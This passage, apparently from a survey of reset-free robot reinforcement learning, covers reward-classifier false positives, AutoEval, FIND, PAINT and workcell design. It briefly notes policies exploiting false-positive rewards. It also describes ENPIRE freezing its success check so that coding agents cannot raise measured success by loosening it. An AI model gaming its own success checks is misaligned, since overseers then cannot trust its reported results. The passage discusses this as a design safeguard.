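In the cloth-covering task, about 85% of the positive verdicts were false, even though Yang and colleagues describe the false-positive rates as low. This happened because only about 6% of the observations were real successes. Many of the false positives could have ended an attempt too soon.

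The policy still improved, perhaps because a real success was about three times as likely as a failure to earn a reward (19% against 6%). The learning algorithm also penalised departures from the demonstrations, which limited how much the policy could exploit the false positives. Without that penalty, the policy's behaviour got worse during training. In simulation, the frozen model led to better policies than a classifier that VICE kept retraining. That result probably depends on the good starting policy and the penalty, so it is not a general argument against retraining.

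### AutoEval: strict resets for fair tests

To compare policies, a laboratory needs to start them all from similar scenes. For *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built robot stations that test other people's policies around the clock. After each trial, a success classifier scores the result, a reset policy restores the scene and a reset classifier checks it. If the check fails, the reset policy tries again. After about three failures in a row, the program messages a person on call.

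The success classifier is a vision-language model fine-tuned on about 1,000 images. In one scene, it classifies a toy eggplant as in the sink, in the basket, or somewhere unusable ("invalid"). "Basket" means that the task succeeded if the goal was to fill the basket, and that the robot can start if the goal is to empty it. "Invalid" means that a person has to help.

The reset policy learned from 50 to 100 demonstrations that started where successful and failed trials had ended. Zhou and colleagues used it only once it succeeded more than 95% of the time. At a 95% success rate, three failures in a row would happen about once in 8,000 resets if failures were independent. An object that has fallen out of reach makes every reset fail, so three failures in a row are good evidence that the robot can't reset the scene by itself.

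When Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 trials with the eggplant, they still found three in which the reset had failed and the classifier then counted the trial as a success. Across six policies and five tasks, the automatic system recorded 408 successes in 1,500 trials, while human-run tests of the same size recorded 379. The excess is small, and the automatic scores agreed closely with the human ones (a correlation of 0.94). The same fault would be more serious in a reward signal, because it would reward a learning policy for standing still whenever a reset failed.

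After about eight hours of continuous operation, the scores of an unchanged policy began to fall, apparently because the robot's motors were overheating. In unattended training, such a drop could be mistaken for a fault in the policy or the detector. The stations now pause for 20 minutes every six hours.

### FIND: choosing a task that fits the scene

A robot that could restore any scene would already have much of the skill it is meant to learn. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore had the robot choose a task that suits the current scene instead of resetting it. Their system, FIND, gives a vision-language model an image of the table and has it identify which of eight tasks are possible. If the drawer is open, for example, the robot can practise closing it.

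FIND favours the possible tasks that the robot fails most often. Each task has a weight of $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is its success rate over the last 20 attempts, with a small minimum so that every task can still be picked. Suppose three tasks are possible, with recent success rates of 90%, 70% and 50%. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the robot picks them 11%, 33% and 56% of the time. Learning was markedly slower without this preference.

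After the attempt, the model compares images from before and after and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Comparing the two guards against rewarding a task that was already done. Fang and colleagues tested five models on 100 examples of judging whether a task was possible and 100 of judging whether it had succeeded. GPT-5.6 Terra, which they used for training, was right about whether a task was possible 96% of the time and about success in all 100 cases. The other four were right about success 95% to 98% of the time. Even a perfect score on 100 examples is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or about 14 wrong rewards in the 456 attempts of a six-hour run.

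A wrong choice of task also affects later choices. If the model sends the robot to open a drawer that is already open, the attempt should count as a failure. That lowers the task's recent success rate, so FIND will choose it more often.

The policy combined π0.5, a general-purpose model fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task and then frozen, with a small network that learned corrections to its actions. Over five training runs, average success as judged by people rose from 55% to 71.9%. The model's own running estimate ended at 70.4%, so it did not noticeably overstate the policy's success.

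FIND needs tasks that undo one another. Its eight tasks form four pairs, such as hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. Irreversible tasks, such as cutting a vegetable or pouring glue, can't be paired this way.

### Recognising a stuck scene

Counting failed resets is a slow way to detect that an object is gone. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise irreversible states, from which the robot can't return without help. Their method, PAINT, calls for a person when the estimated probability that the state is reversible falls below 0.5.

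The classifier needs labelled examples, but a person doesn't have to label every step. Once a mug has fallen off the table, every later step is irreversible too, so the label changes at most once in a recording. The person can find the moment of the fall by labelling the middle step, discarding the half that can't contain the fall, and repeating. A recording of 25,000 steps needs about 15 labels, which the person gives when they come to reset the scene anyway.

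The same labels teach the policy to avoid getting stuck. For a transition into an irreversible state, PAINT sets the value to

$$\frac{R_{\min}-\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward in the task and $\varepsilon$ is a small extra penalty. This is the total from receiving slightly less than the worst reward forever. With a lowest reward of 0, a penalty of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it comes to −10. Knocking the mug off the table is then worse than any amount of failure on it.

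In simulation, PAINT required 80 resets while learning to move a mug and 124 while learning to insert a peg, about one per 25,000 steps. An earlier method, Leave No Trace, required far more. It triggers a request for help whenever the backward policy fails to reach the starting state, even though the robot is often not stuck and could continue.

Labelling still takes considerable work. The peg task needed about 2,083 labels, which would take nearly six hours at ten seconds each. The classifier can also fail the first time a new problem occurs. If the robot has never dropped a peg, the classifier may classify the empty table as reversible, and the robot will keep practising with nothing to hold. A limit on how long the robot can go without succeeding would be a useful backup. Xie and colleagues did not test PAINT on a real robot, where some irreversible events also cause damage.

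Two works from late 2026, *REVERSAL-BENCH* and *Practice Is Not Free*, measure the difficulty and physical toll of practice without resets.

### Keeping objects within reach

The workcell can prevent some stuck scenes, which is easier than detecting them. A bin with sloping sides returns a dropped ball to the middle, and a short tether keeps a toy from leaving the table. R3L's valve was fixed in place and its beads could not leave their rod, which helps explain how the hand could practise alone for hours. Zhou and colleagues taped the drawer unit and the cloth to the table, and covered a sink with thin plastic so the gripper would not jam in it. They also limited the arm's reach and joint effort.

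Other equipment performs the reset. Springs can close a door, and a motor turned back the valve described earlier. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* also mentions a project in which a second robot picked up fallen balls.

Such aids can change what the policy learns. A tether pulls on the object and appears in the camera image, so a policy may learn to depend on it, much as Hu and colleagues' humanoid leaned on its ropes. A steep bin that always returns the ball to the same spot gives the policy no practice with the ball elsewhere. The valve's motor avoided this problem by turning the valve to a random angle each time.

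Walls and tethers also solve only part of the problem. A person had to restore the scene 30 times during FIND's six-hour run, and only two of those cases involved an object out of reach. In 21 cases the robot had dropped something in an awkward position, such as a mug lying at an unusual angle, and in seven it could not separate objects that were jammed together. The policy's demonstrations included few such arrangements, so demonstrations of recovery would probably have helped more than a fence around the table.

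### How much help the robots needed

| System | Running time | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| R3L | 5 and 17 hours | None during practice |
| MEDAL++ | 10–30 hours per task | Resets throughout the first 30 minutes, then about one an hour |
| RoboFuME | 2–4 hours per task | One reset every 15–35 attempts |
| AutoEval | 24 hours | 3 interventions in about 850 trials |
| FIND | 6 hours | 30 interventions in 456 attempts |

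The differences depend heavily on the tasks. AutoEval's 24-hour run used only a drawer, which cannot roll out of reach, while FIND's robot handled mugs and stacked cubes. FIND needed help once every 15 attempts, about as often as RoboFuME did on its cloth tasks three years earlier, but FIND's robot practised eight tasks in one scene.

A robot can lose more time waiting for help than being helped. An intervention in AutoEval took about a minute. Zhou and colleagues assumed that a person would respond within 30 minutes by day and 8 hours at night, and estimated that a station would be usable for about 19 hours a day. With the same daytime delay, FIND's 30 interventions would add 15 hours of waiting to six hours of practice. FIND's longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, so somebody has to stay nearby but can do other work between interventions.

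Many recent systems, including SOLE-R1, Robometer and RECAP, still rely on people for resets. *ALOE* (2026), a method for improving general-purpose robot policies, also relies on human supervision during practice, and the paper names automatic resets as the next step.

*ENPIRE* comes closest to removing people from the daily work. Before training, coding agents combine tools for finding objects, planning movements and grasping into a reset routine for each task. For inserting a graphics card, the routine locates the card, pulls it out of its slot and carries it back to a starting position. It uses readings from the gripper's motor to detect whether the card is slipping, and retries steps that fail. It returns the robot to the start of the hardest part of the task, so the robot spends little time practicing easy movements.

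People give feedback while the agents build the reset routine and the success check. The agents cannot change either once training begins, so they cannot raise the measured success rate by loosening the check. Eight stations then run without supervision. The grippers limit their force, so a bad contact makes the robot stall instead of breaking the part. Any movement outside a safe region ends the attempt and triggers a reset.
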